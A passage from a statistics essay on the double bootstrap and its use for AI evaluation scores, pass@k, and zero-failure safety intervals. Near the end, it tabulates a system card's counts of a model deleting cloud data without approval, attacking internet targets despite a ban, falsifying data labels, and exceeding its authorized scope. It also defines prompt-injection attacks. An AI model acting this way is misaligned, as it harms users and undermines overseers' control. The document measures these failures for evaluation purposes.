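and the interval consists of the candidates with u₂ between 0.025 and 0.975. This is the same as calibrating the two ends of the basic interval separately.

For the typical data set with φ̂ = 0.8, the true value φ = 1 has u₁ = 0.19, when it should be near 0.5. Over repeated data sets, u₁ falls below 0.025 about 27% of the time. Although u₁ isn't uniform, it is a pivot because it depends on the data only through φ̂/φ. Bootstrapping it once more therefore finds its exact distribution and gives u₂ = 0.51.

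Hall and Martin (1988), in *On Bootstrap Resampling and Iteration*, put bias correction, coverage and the length of intervals into one framework. Each problem becomes an equation that the evaluator could solve exactly if they knew the population, which *The Bootstrap and Edgeworth Expansion* calls the population equation. For bias, the unknown t is the amount to add to the estimate:

E(θ̂ + t − θ) = 0

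For coverage, t is the nominal level:

P(the interval with nominal level t contains θ) − 0.95 = 0

The bootstrap solves the same equation with the fitted model in place of the population. Its solution is slightly off, so the next iteration adds a second adjustment to t and solves for that adjustment by simulating one level further down. In principle, this correction can be repeated beyond two levels.

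### How fast the error shrinks

The classical argument for iterating the bootstrap is based on how quickly errors shrink as the total sample size N grows, with the number of parameters fixed. For a smooth function of averages, the plug-in estimate has bias of order 1/N. Chang and Hall show that one level of simulation reduces the bias to order 1/N², and two levels reduce it to order 1/N³.

Resampling reduces the bias because θ̂ is close to θ. If the bias is c(θ)/N, the first level estimates it as c(θ̂)/N, with an error of (c(θ̂) − c(θ))/N. In a single data set, θ̂ typically differs from θ by an amount of order 1/√N, but these differences go in both directions and largely cancel on average. The average difference between c(θ̂) and c(θ) is then of order 1/N, so the average error in the bias estimate is of order 1/N². The same argument applies to the second level.

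Chang and Hall find that a second level of resampling multiplies coverage error by a factor of 1/√N for one-sided intervals and 1/N for two-sided ones, so one-sided coverage improves more slowly. The table applies these factors to the usual starting errors.

| Interval | One-sided error, one level | One-sided error, two levels | Two-sided error, one level | Two-sided error, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
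| Percentile or basic | 1/√N | 1/N | 1/N | 1/N² |
| Studentized | 1/N | 1/N^(3/2) | 1/N | 1/N² |

For a one-sided percentile interval, halving the error takes four times as much data without calibration and twice as much with it.

These orders come from an Edgeworth expansion, which writes a distribution as a normal distribution plus corrections that shrink with N. If T is the estimate's error divided by its estimated standard error, then

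P(T ≤ x) = Φ(x) + A(x)/√N + D(x)/N + …

where Φ is the normal distribution function, A captures bias and skewness, and D captures finer features of the shape. The normal interval ignores A, so its one-sided error is of order 1/√N. The studentized bootstrap replaces A with an estimate computed from the simulations. That estimate is itself off by about 1/√N, which leaves an error of 1/√N × 1/√N = 1/N. Hall (1986), in *On the Number of Bootstrap Simulations Required to Construct a Confidence Interval*, gives the same improvement for the studentized interval. The percentile and basic intervals do worse because they use the spread of the simulated estimates without allowing for the fact that this spread tends to be too small in some data sets and too large in others, in step with the error in θ̂. They therefore get A wrong.

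For a two-sided interval, the relevant probability is P(T ≤ x) − P(T ≤ −x). The function A takes the same value at x and −x, so it cancels, and the first remaining error term is of order 1/N. Extra misses at one end therefore offset a shortfall at the other. An interval can have a small two-sided error and still miss 4% of the time on one side and 1% on the other.

Calibration measures the coverage error at θ̂ and subtracts it. For a one-sided interval, this error is of order 1/√N, and its values at θ̂ and θ differ by order 1/N. This difference does not average out as it does with bias, because the data sets with an unusually high or low θ̂ are also the ones whose intervals tend to miss. Lee and Young (2003), in *Prepivoting by weighted bootstrap iteration*, identify this correlation as the source of the remaining error and show that each further round of prepivoting reduces the order of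 the error by another factor of √N. For two-sided intervals, the odd powers of 1/√N cancel between the two ends at every stage, so the error drops directly from order 1/N to order 1/N².

McCarthy and colleagues prove the 1/N and 1/N² rates for calibrated percentile intervals in linear regression, even when the true relationship isn't linear and the target is the best straight-line approximation. Ghosh and Polansky obtain 1/N² for regions that cover several parameters at once. Most of this theory concerns nonparametric resampling, but Lee and Young (2004) show that the parametric bootstrap also reduces error quite generally when applied to an approximately normal pivot. A second level offers less improvement for the slope of a regression, because an ordinary studentized interval already has a two-sided error of order 1/N² (Hall, 1989, *Unusual Properties of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals in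 Regression Problems*).

All these results give rates without the constants in front of them. They guarantee that the double bootstrap is more accurate when N is large enough, but an evaluator with 40 tasks cannot use them to determine whether 40 is enough.

### Two conditions

Both uses of the second level measure an error at θ̂ and apply it to data generated at θ. This works if the error changes little between θ̂ and θ, which normally requires two conditions.

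The first condition is smoothness, which means that the distribution of the estimate's error must change gradually as the parameters change, without jumps or kinks near their true values. Chang and Hall assume that the score is a function of averages with six bounded derivatives, and that the data have six finite moments. For confidence intervals they also assume that the data are not confined to evenly spaced values, an assumption that counts of passes and failures violate. The theory does not cover the sample median, and Brown, Hall and Young (2001) report in *The smoothed median and the bootstrap* that calibrating the median's percentile interval fails to give the usual gain.

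The second condition is that the fitted model converges to the truth as data accumulate, so θ̂ ends up close to θ. This fails if the real success curve lies outside the fitted family. Both levels then simulate from the wrong kind of curve, so the first-level data sets test the interval on a different problem from the evaluator's. The condition can also fail when the number of parameters grows with the data. With five runs per task, the double correction settles at 0.992 however many tasks there are. The remaining 0.008 is about a tenth of the corrected estimate's standard error for 100 tasks, but slightly more than one standard error for 10,000.

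Calibration can work without convergence if the interval's coverage is the same at θ̂ as at θ. In the variance example, φ̂ never approaches φ, but the interval's coverage is 71% whatever the true variance is, so calibration would give exact coverage if the evaluator could simulate enough data. An evaluator can investigate whether coverage varies by simulating data from several parameter values around θ̂ and comparing the coverage at each.

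In Higgins and Jochmans's labour-force model, that comparison would have revealed a problem, because the basic interval's coverage fell as the true coefficient rose. When the true coefficient is 1.5, the estimates average about 1.0, so the second level would typically give a coverage estimate of around 92%. The evaluator would then widen or shift the interval enough to correct a shortfall of 3 percentage points, when the actual shortfall is 17.

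## How much does it improve coverage in simulations, and what does it cost?

The theory gives error rates without constants, so evaluators can only learn from simulations whether the double bootstrap helps at realistic sample sizes. In ordinary problems with at least several dozen observations, it usually improves coverage, typically by a few percentage points. With fewer observations it is unreliable, and at any sample size it needs far more model fits than an ordinary bootstrap.

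### Means, medians and other basic quantities

Zrimšek and Štrumbelj (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty*, compared confidence interval methods for six quantities (the mean, median, standard deviation, correlation, and 5th and 95th percentiles), seven populations and sample sizes from 4 to 256. They simulated 10,000 data sets for each of 1,302 combinations. Their double bootstrap resamples the observations and calibrates each end of a percentile interval. The main alternative was the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, which adjusts the percentile interval with a formula instead of a second level of resampling.

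The table gives the share of their two-sided 90% and 95% intervals whose coverage was clearly wrong, which for a 95% interval means outside roughly 92.5% to 97.5%.

| Interval | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 256 | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double bootstrap | 50% | 52% | 10% | 3% | 33% |
| BCa | 89% | 63% | 35% | 6% | 48% |
| Percentile | 78% | 63% | 32% | 8% | 48% |
| Studentized | 72% | 76% | 66% | 60% | 67% |
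| Basic | 100% | 85% | 79% | 63% | 82% |

At 64 observations, the double bootstrap fails in a tenth of cases, and the BCa and percentile intervals fail in about a third. At 8 observations, the gap between the double bootstrap and BCa is even wider, but the double bootstrap fails in half of cases. By 256 observations, all three methods fail at similar rates. Under a much stricter standard for one-sided intervals, equivalent to requiring 94.5% coverage from a nominal 95% interval, the double bootstrap fails in 64% of cases and BCa in 78%.

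The basic interval ranks last in this table, although it did far better than the percentile interval in the variance example with five runs per task. These tests contain little of the kind of bias in that example, so it would be a mistake to use this table to choose a starting interval for a badly biased score.

On small samples, the double bootstrap can miss the intended coverage by a wide margin. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj also averaged the size of the coverage errors, and on that measure a plain normal interval with a bootstrap standard error did better overall than the double bootstrap. The worst cases were extreme percentiles with 32 observations or fewer. Neither level of resampling can produce a value above the largest one observed. In a sample of 16, there is a 44% chance that every observation falls below the population's 95th percentile, and then no calibration can make a percentile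 interval reach it.

The calibrated endpoints also vary more. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj compared each interval with an exact one, computed from the known sampling distribution. For the mean, the double bootstrap's endpoints were on average 60% further from the exact ones than the normal interval's were. Some of this extra distance comes with better coverage. For a one-sided 95% interval for the standard deviation, with 32 normally distributed observations, the double bootstrap covered the true value 93.7% of the time and the studentized interval 86.3%, but the studentized endpoints were closer to the exact ones.

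### Fitted models

All of those tests resampled observations. Menéndez, Fan and colleagues (2018) report a much smaller comparison for the parametric bootstrap in *Simultaneous adjustment of bias and coverage probabilities for confidence intervals*. They simulated 1,000 normal samples and computed nominal 95% intervals for the mean and for the variance.

| Interval | Coverage, mean | Coverage, variance | Seconds per interval, variance |
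|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric bootstrap | 94.6% | 91.8% | 0.27 |
| Parametric bootstrap with their correction | 94.9% | 95.6% | 7.31 |
| Double bootstrap | 95.2% | 96.4% | 8.16 |

Coverage for the mean needed no correction. For the variance, the second level of bootstrapping removed a shortfall of about three percentage points and may have overcorrected, and it took 30 times as much computing time. Each coverage figure is based on 1,000 samples and has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

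Their correction simulates data sets from the fitted model, computes an interval for each, and shifts both ends of the real interval by the amounts that would have given the right coverage in the simulations. Correcting a bootstrap interval this way still takes two levels, but correcting an interval from a formula takes only one, so this form of calibration needs the least computation. In a model of extreme rainfall, a convenient formula gave intervals that covered the true parameters only 9% to 52% of the time. Correcting them with 500 simulated data sets brought coverage to between 94% and 96%. However, the formula's intervals were too narrow rather than badly off centre, and the method assumes that the estimate converges to the truth.

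Regression slopes are a harder test when the true relationship is curved. McCarthy and colleagues simulated 48 combinations of curve, noise and sample size (32 to 256), aiming for 90% coverage. Their calibrated percentile interval missed the target by 3.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.9 for BCa and 5.8 for the best interval based on a robust standard error. Its coverage was still below 90% in 31 of the 48 cases, but in 27 of those it came closer than every alternative. Its intervals were also longer, with an average length of 1.39, compared with 1.16 for the other methods excluding two poor performers.

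McCarthy and colleagues then took a data set of 119,983 criminal offences, treated the regression coefficients from the full set as the true values, and drew 10,000 random subsamples of 500. Only the calibrated interval reached 90% coverage for every coefficient. For the coefficient on previous days in jail, the other intervals averaged 87%. They also report that a studentized version of the double bootstrap was erratic in small samples. It divides by a standard error that is itself a bootstrap estimate, and in some resamples that estimate is close to zero.

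A second level can also account for the noise that a bias correction adds, which the basic interval leaves out. Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, study logistic models that predict medical outcomes. Such a model looks too accurate on the patients used to fit it, so analysts estimate this optimism by bootstrap and subtract it. Takano and colleagues re-estimate the optimism inside every resample and compare this with a one-level shortcut that keeps the first estimate.

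With 40 events (such as deaths) per predictor, the nested intervals for two measures of calibration (how well predicted risks match actual ones) contained the true value 93.3% to 95.5% of the time, compared with 89.9% to 95.3% for the shortcut. The gap was wider with less data. At one event per predictor, the shortcut's intervals for the area under the curve, a standard accuracy measure, were 77% as wide as the nested ones.

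An older nested method also runs a bootstrap inside each resample, but it performed very poorly in the same simulations. Its spread reflects the average performance of models developed on repeated samples, whereas the intervals were meant to cover the performance of the one model actually fitted. As a result, its coverage for the calibration measures fell as the data grew, to about 15–20% at 40 events per predictor.

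At one event per predictor, up to a fifth of the simulated data sets yielded no usable interval because too many refits did not converge. A logistic curve has no finite best fit if all the successes lie on one side of some difficulty level and all the failures on the other. Resampled data can have this property even when the real data do not. Dropping the failed fits without reporting them is risky because they come from the most extreme resampled data sets, which the tails of the interval depend on.

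### Counting the fits

*High-dimensional bootstrap and asymptotic expansion* (2024) notes that with B first-level data sets and C second-level data sets for each, the evaluator must compute the score 1 + B + B·C times. These repetitions require refitting the model of outcomes but not rerunning the AI system, so the computing time depends on how long one fit takes.

| Draws (B × C) | Fits | At 1 millisecond each | At 3 seconds each |
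|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, one level only | 1,001 | 1 second | 50 minutes |
| 1,000 × 1 | 2,001 | 2 seconds | 1.7 hours |
| 2,000 × 44 | 90,001 | 1.5 minutes | 3 days |
| 1,000 × 250 | 251,001 | 4 minutes | 9 days |
| 2,000 × 2,000 | 4,002,001 | 67 minutes | 139 days |

The times are for one processor. The first-level data sets are independent, so 100 processors would cut nine days to about two hours. McCarthy and colleagues, who used the largest design in the table, say the same calculations run orders of magnitude faster in C++ than in R, the language most statisticians use.

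Checking the method takes much more computation than using it. An evaluator might estimate the double bootstrap's coverage at a single set of parameter values by simulating 1,000 data sets and running all 251,001 fits on each. That takes about three days at a millisecond per fit and 24 years at three seconds. Takano and colleagues used 1,000 × 100 draws on each of 1,000 data sets in each of 70 scenarios, or roughly seven billion fits.

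### Simulation error and how to divide the draws

Two evaluators who calibrate the same interval with different random seeds will get slightly different answers. If they estimate coverage from B = 1,000 first-level intervals and the true coverage is 95%, the estimate has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. In the earlier example, raising the nominal level from 95% to 98% raised simulated coverage from 90% to 95%, so an error of 0.7 points in coverage moves the calibrated level by about 0.4 points, to 97.6% or 98.4%. The error matters more when the evaluator calibrates each end separately, because each side then has only about 25 misses, give or take five.

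Using too few second-level draws causes a different error, which adding first-level data sets does not reduce. A nominal 98% interval needs the 1% and 99% quantiles of the second-level estimates, and 44 draws are too few to estimate the 1% quantile accurately. With 250 draws, that quantile falls between the second and third lowest values. This coarseness distorts the calibrated level by an amount of order 1/C, where C is the number of second-level draws.

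Booth and Hall proposed in 1994 that C should grow in proportion to √B. The random error from the first level is of order 1/√B and the distortion from the second is of order 1/C, so this rule keeps the two in balance. The rule doesn't specify the constant. Menéndez and colleagues took C ≈ √B, which gives 2,000 × 44, while Chang and Hall took C = 10√B. On a budget of 250,000 fits, C ≈ √B means about 4,000 × 63 and C = 10√B means about 855 × 292. Davison and Hinkley's textbook, which *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk* cites, recommends about 1,000 × 250, close to Chang and Hall's split. If the calibrated level is likely to be extreme, more second-level draws are safer.

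Simulation studies can make the numbers of bootstrap draws look less important than they are. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj would have reached the same conclusions with 100 draws as with 1,000, and *Double bootstrapping for visualising the distribution of descriptive statistics of functional data* (2021) reports similar coverage for four different combinations of B and C. Coverage is an average over thousands of data sets, so much of the simulation error cancels, but an evaluator publishes only one interval, and its error isn't averaged out. Noise can also make a bad method look better. When Takano and colleagues reduced the number of second-level draws, the older nested method's intervals got wider and its coverage rose, only because of the added noise.

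Hesterberg suggests measuring simulation error by bootstrapping the bootstrap output. The evaluator resamples the finished list of estimates, recomputes the ends of the interval each time, and takes the standard deviation of each end. In one of his examples, 10,000 resamples gave a percentile interval from 10.09 to 25.40, with simulation errors of 0.07 and 0.14 in the two ends. The same method works for a calibrated interval, without any new fits, if the evaluator keeps each first-level data set together with its second-level estimates.

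Bias correction takes far less computation. By Chang and Hall's variance formula, the simulation error is about 7% of the estimate's standard error with 1,000 first-level data sets and one second-level data set for each, and about 2% with 10,000 first-level data sets. Their theory also implies that the number of first-level data sets, B, must be of order N⁵ for N observations before simulation error falls below the bias that remains after two levels. For 40 observations, that would be about 100 million data sets. This many are unnecessary because the remaining bias is negligible compared with the sampling error.

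A second correction may not be worth making when the bias is small. In *On linkage bias-correction for estimators using iterated bootstraps*, Tam, Wang and colleagues (2025) study statistics distorted by wrongly matched records. They warn that further bootstrap levels can add variance without usefully reducing bias. Even detecting the gain from a second level takes a number of draws proportional to N³, which they call impractical. They instead propose a test that estimates how much the change from one more level would vary between samples, and stopping when an interval for that change includes zero.

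### Shortcuts with one inner draw

The fast double bootstrap sets C = 1. Davidson and MacKinnon (2002), in *Fast Double Bootstrap Tests of Nonnested Linear Regression Models*, say it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary bootstrap. They developed it for hypothesis tests, where it can do well. In a limited set of simulations, *Bootstrapping F test for testing Random Effects in Linear Mixed Models* (2018) found no notable difference between it and a full double bootstrap with 999 × 150 draws.

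The fast version loses more accuracy when used for intervals. A single second-level draw gives almost no information about the error distribution in its own first-level data set, so the method pools all B second-level errors and uses the pooled quantiles for every data set. A full double bootstrap gives each first-level data set its own interval, some narrow and some wide, so it can show when narrow intervals tend to go with bad estimates, which pooling hides. In Chang and Hall's simulations with 20 observations from skewed populations, the full double bootstrap had more accurate coverage than either the fast version or an ordinary bootstrap.

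The fast version can still help with a large bias, because the pooled errors show how the bias changes from one level to the next. In the variance example, it would give an interval of about 0.89 to 1.09 for the typical data set. Its coverage would be roughly 85%, compared with 71% for the basic interval and 95% for full calibration with unlimited draws.

Other shortcuts keep the second level but stop it early. For a test, the evaluator only needs to know whether each second-level p-value is above or below the first-level one, which is often clear after a few draws. *High-dimensional bootstrap and asymptotic expansion* credits Nankervis with similar stopping rules for intervals. These rules skip only the draws that cannot affect the result, so they lose no accuracy at a fixed confidence level, but the amount of computation they save varies between data sets. Lee and Young (1995), in *Asymptotic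 Iterated Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, replace the second level with a formula derived from asymptotic expansions. The formula is fast to compute, but someone has to work out the expansion for the particular score, and it is only an approximation in small samples.

### Use on AI evaluations

There seems to be no published case of a double bootstrap applied to an AI evaluation score. Computing time can't fully explain this, because fitting a curve to 40 tasks takes about a millisecond and a full calibration would finish in minutes. For a model that takes seconds to fit, computing time is a more serious obstacle. The existing evidence also comes mostly from continuous measurements, while AI evaluations mostly record passes and failures. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj left out proportions.

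## Does it work for pass rates, rare failures and rankings?

A pass rate is an average of ones and zeros. If the tasks are a random sample from their population, this average is unbiased, so a second level of resampling has no bias to correct. With independent tasks and one run of each, the parametric and nonparametric bootstraps are the same procedure, since both draw the number of passes from a binomial distribution with the observed pass rate. Calibration could still improve the interval's coverage, but pass/fail data limit the improvement.

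### Mid-range pass rates

A system that attempts 40 tasks can get only 41 different scores, so any method that uses only the score can produce at most 41 intervals. If the system passes 20 tasks, the 95% percentile interval runs from 35% to 65%. Calibration requires a nominal level at which 95% of the intervals simulated at a true pass rate of 50% contain 50%. No such level exists, because simulated coverage jumps from 91.9% to 96.2% when the nominal level becomes high enough for the intervals from data sets with 14 or 26 passes to contain 50%.

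Coverage also jumps as the true pass rate changes. For the uncalibrated percentile interval, it falls from 96.2% at a true rate of 50% to about 94.1% at 50.1%, because the interval from 14 passes ends at exactly 50% and so excludes the higher rate. These jumps and the one-sided error that calibration should remove both shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so the theoretical gain from a second bootstrap level disappears. With 400 tasks, the jumps are still about half a percentage point. Losing this gain matters little in practice, because the Wilson interval works well for mid-range pass rates and needs no simulation.

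Discreteness has less effect on the crossing point of a fitted curve, which depends on both the number of tasks the system passed and their total difficulty. With four tasks at each of ten difficulty levels, these two totals have about 2,700 possible combinations.

Clustered tasks cause larger errors than discreteness does. In Qiu's test with 100 maths problems from 10 templates, an interval calculated as if the problems were independent had 51% coverage. A double bootstrap that simulated 100 independent problems would estimate coverage at close to 95% and leave the interval almost unchanged. The evaluator has to resample whole templates at both levels, but with 10 templates this leaves few distinct ones, on average 6.5 in a first-level data set and about 4.9 in a second-level one.

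Different wordings of the same question also form a cluster. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) compared seven open-weight models' scores on the original wording of eight tasks with their average scores over many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. They propose a clustered bootstrap that accounts for the rewordings. If a benchmark has only one wording of each question, resampling can't measure this error because the data don't show how scores change with wording.

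### Pass@k within the number of attempts

Pass@k is a curved function of the success rate, so estimates of it can be biased. If a system solves a task on 10% of attempts, its true pass@5, or chance of at least one success in five attempts, is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.410. An evaluator who makes ten attempts and puts the observed success rate into this formula will get 0.349 on average. The average is too low because overestimating the success rate raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. All ten attempts fail in 35% of cases, which makes the estimate zero.

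This bias changes smoothly with the success rate, so the double bootstrap corrects most of it. The table gives exact averages for the example. Each level simulates ten new attempts from the previous level's observed rate.

| Levels of simulation | Average estimate at the last level | Corrected pass@5 | Shortfall from 0.410 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.349 | 0.349 | 0.061 |
| One | 0.305 | 0.392 | 0.017 |
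| Two | 0.272 | 0.403 | 0.006 |

However, an evaluator can remove the bias completely without simulating anything. If c of the m attempts succeed, the formula

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

gives the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one success, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. With one success in ten attempts, half of the sets of five include it, so the estimate is 0.5, compared with 0.410 from the plug-in formula. Over all possible outcomes the estimates average exactly 0.410. The benchmark's score is then a plain average of unbiased task scores, and the usual intervals for an average apply. For the attempts on a single task, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the estimator's exact variance.

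The plug-in estimate of pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is biased in the opposite direction. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* notes that it is too high, which makes systems look more reliable than they are. For a system with a 90% success rate and ten attempts, the true pass^5 is 0.590, but the plug-in estimate averages 0.651. Counting sets of attempts removes this bias too.

Security testers use pass@k to measure the chance that at least one of k attacks succeeds. A prompt injection succeeds when instructions hidden in material an agent reads divert it into a harmful action. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

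### Pass@k beyond the number of attempts

The unbiased formula for pass@k works only when k is at most m, the number of attempts. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov to prove that no other formula is unbiased for larger k. The average value of anything calculated from m attempts is a polynomial in the success rate of degree at most m, so it cannot equal pass@k, which has degree k, at every success rate.

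Simulation does not overcome this limit. In the earlier pass@100 example, with 32 attempts per task and a true value of 63%, the plug-in estimate averaged 27% and the first-level refits averaged 18%. One level of correction therefore raises the estimate to about 35%. Second-level refits would average about 14%, so a second level of correction raises it to only about 39%. The estimate stays too low because nearly three-quarters of the tasks have no successes in their 32 attempts, and these tasks stay at zero in every simulation.

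Evaluators who need to extrapolate usually fit a distribution of success rates across tasks. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a beta distribution, and *Few Trials, Many Metrics* uses a mixture of several. A task with no successes then gets a range of plausible rates instead of zero. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* tested its method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark with 80 recorded attempts per task. The method used only five of those attempts to extrapolate to k = 60. On 3,600 graduate-level science questions, the average error fell from 13.7 percentage points for the plug-in estimate to 1.4. On a set of only 30 competition maths problems, it fell from 12.9 to 4.8.

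The same work calculates intervals with a formula based on the curvature of the likelihood. In a test with 30 maths problems, the intervals contained the 80-attempt reference value for all 20 models, but they were 25 to 30 points wide. A parametric bootstrap could check such a formula on a small benchmark by simulating new data from the fitted mixture and counting how often the interval contains the known answer.

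No bootstrap can check whether the fitted distribution makes correct predictions for more attempts per task than were observed. For example, if an evaluator runs every task once and the system passes half of them, the system might have a 50% chance on each task, which makes pass@2 equal to 75%. It might also always solve half the tasks and never solve the others, which makes pass@2 equal to 50%. Both possibilities predict the same data, however many tasks the benchmark contains.

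Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove more generally that with n attempts per task, the counts of successes determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success rates. Pass@k for k larger than n normally depends on more than those moments. Using public data with 10,000 attempts per problem, they examined what an evaluator with only 16 attempts per problem could infer about 1,000 attempts. For Llama-3-70B on a set of maths problems, the largest failure rate compatible with the data was about 2,600 times the smallest. For another of the four cases, the factor was only 1.5. With 64 attempts per problem, the possible range on the maths problems shrank to about 3%.

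A double bootstrap from a fitted beta distribution would not reveal this ambiguity, because both levels simulate success rates from beta distributions. The procedure therefore measures how accurately an evaluator can recover a beta distribution from the counts. Singh and Singh found that for one set of school maths problems, a beta forecast understated the remaining failures at 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85, under their preferred treatment of problems with no recorded successes.

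They also give a conservative interval that assumes no shape for the distribution. Let a and b be the lower and upper ends of an exact binomial interval for the share of tasks with no success in n attempts. The failure rate at k attempts then lies between a^(k/n) and b. If 200 of 1,000 tasks have no success in 16 attempts, the interval for this share runs from about 17.6% to 22.6%, so pass@1000 is between 77% and 100%.

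### When no failures occur

Safety evaluators often observe no failures. The estimated failure rate is then zero, so the data sets simulated at both levels of the bootstrap also contain no failures. The percentile and basic intervals both consist of the single point zero, and the studentized interval requires dividing zero by zero. Calibration does not widen the first two intervals, because the true rate in the simulations is zero and every simulated interval contains it, which makes simulated coverage 100%.

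The true coverage can be far lower. If the true failure rate is 1%, an evaluator who runs 100 trials will see no failures 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The interval misses the true rate in all of those cases, so coverage cannot exceed 63%.

The calculation also fails, but for a different reason, when the evaluator sees one failure in 100 trials. The first-level data sets are simulated with a true failure rate of 1%, and 37% of them contain no failures. The intervals from those data sets contain only zero, so they miss the true rate at every nominal level. Simulated coverage therefore never reaches 95%, and calibration has no solution. The share of simulated data sets with no failures falls below 2.5% only when the evaluator has observed at least four failures in the 100 trials.

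The smoothness condition fails near zero because the standard error, √(θ(1 − θ)/N), falls to zero more and more steeply as θ approaches zero. A small error in the estimated rate therefore has a large effect on the simulated spread. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites work in reliability engineering that makes the same objection to maximum likelihood, which assigns zero probability to any type of failure not yet observed.

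The exact binomial limit, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson limit, avoids the problem. It asks how high the failure rate could be before a result with no failures became improbable. For N trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit U solves (1 − U)^N = 0.05, so

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If N trials produce no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N. For 100 trials, the bound is 3.0%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval uses 0.025 instead of 0.05, which gives 3.6%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

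*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies exact confidence limits to the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. It notes that when harmful answers are rare, the lower limit is often zero unless the evaluator draws a very large number of samples. The exact interval has at least the stated coverage for any true rate if the trials are independent and the evaluator fixed their number in advance.

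OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra contains failure counts of several sizes. OpenAI used the new model to replay 54,218 tasks from its employees' past coding sessions, and an automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It rated 34 tasks 3 or higher, which covers actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research ran their own tests. The card gives 95% confidence intervals for the model's scores on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts but not for these counts, so the table adds them.

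| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Failures | Observed rate | Percentile bootstrap, 95% | Exact binomial, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed coding tasks, rated 3 or higher | 34 of 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.042% to 0.085% | 0.043% to 0.088% |
| Attacks on internet targets despite an explicit ban (UK institute) | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0% to 1.0% | 0.05% to 1.4% |
| False data labels after a warning about the harm (Apollo) | 0 of 20,000 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.018% |
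| Replayed coding tasks, rated 4 | 0 of 54,218 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.007% |

With 34 failures, the ordinary bootstrap interval nearly matches the exact interval, so a second level would add little. With 2 failures in 500, about 13% of the simulated data sets would have no failures, so calibration could not raise simulated coverage above 87%. The exact intervals assume that the tasks are independent, which may be wrong for coding tasks that come from the same people and projects.

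When it announced the model, OpenAI reported that the model went beyond its authorized scope in 0% of cases on one test, compared with 48% for its predecessor. The 0% is hard to interpret without the number of trials, because the one-sided upper limit on the true rate is about 1% after 300 trials with no failures and 0.1% after 3,000. Even a very low limit applies only to situations like those in the test, and OpenAI warns in the system card that a zero rate on the test doesn't establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

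### Forecasting rare behaviour from the largest observed risks

An exact limit after 1,000 safe trials is no help to a developer who expects a billion queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This chance may be one in a million, far too small to notice in a single answer. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the evaluation to the riskiest ones in deployment:

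1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in the evaluation set.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to find Q(n), the probability that only one query in n exceeds.

Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, predicts this straight line for many distributions. For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, so the forecast for the riskiest query is 10⁻⁴ in 10,000 queries and 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, in 100,000.

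Ten points determine the slope of such a line to within about 30% at best. That error would put the forecast for 100,000 queries anywhere from 0.04% to 0.8%, before allowing for any error in the line's shape. Jones and colleagues found errors on this scale when they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries about dangerous substances; 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Averaging the forecasts from many random evaluation sets halved the error for a related quantity, so the choice of evaluation queries causes much of the error.

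The forecasts were also biased. They were too low only 34% of the time, and Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method would be too low 50% of the time. The bias in the estimates of Q(n) is probably larger than this comparison suggests, because the highest of n elicitation probabilities exceeds Q(n) 63% of the time, so a perfect estimate of Q(n) would be too low that often. Jones and colleagues leave reducing the bias and adding uncertainty estimates to future work.

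A parametric double bootstrap could supply both if the tail is a straight line. The evaluator would draw ten new top scores from the fitted line, refit the line to them and extend it again. The error in the forecast score is proportional to the scale of the tail, so calibration can measure the interval's coverage correctly, as in the variance example. Resampling the queries with replacement would work much worse, because no resample can contain a riskier query than the riskiest one observed. Neither version can test whether the line stays straight beyond the data.

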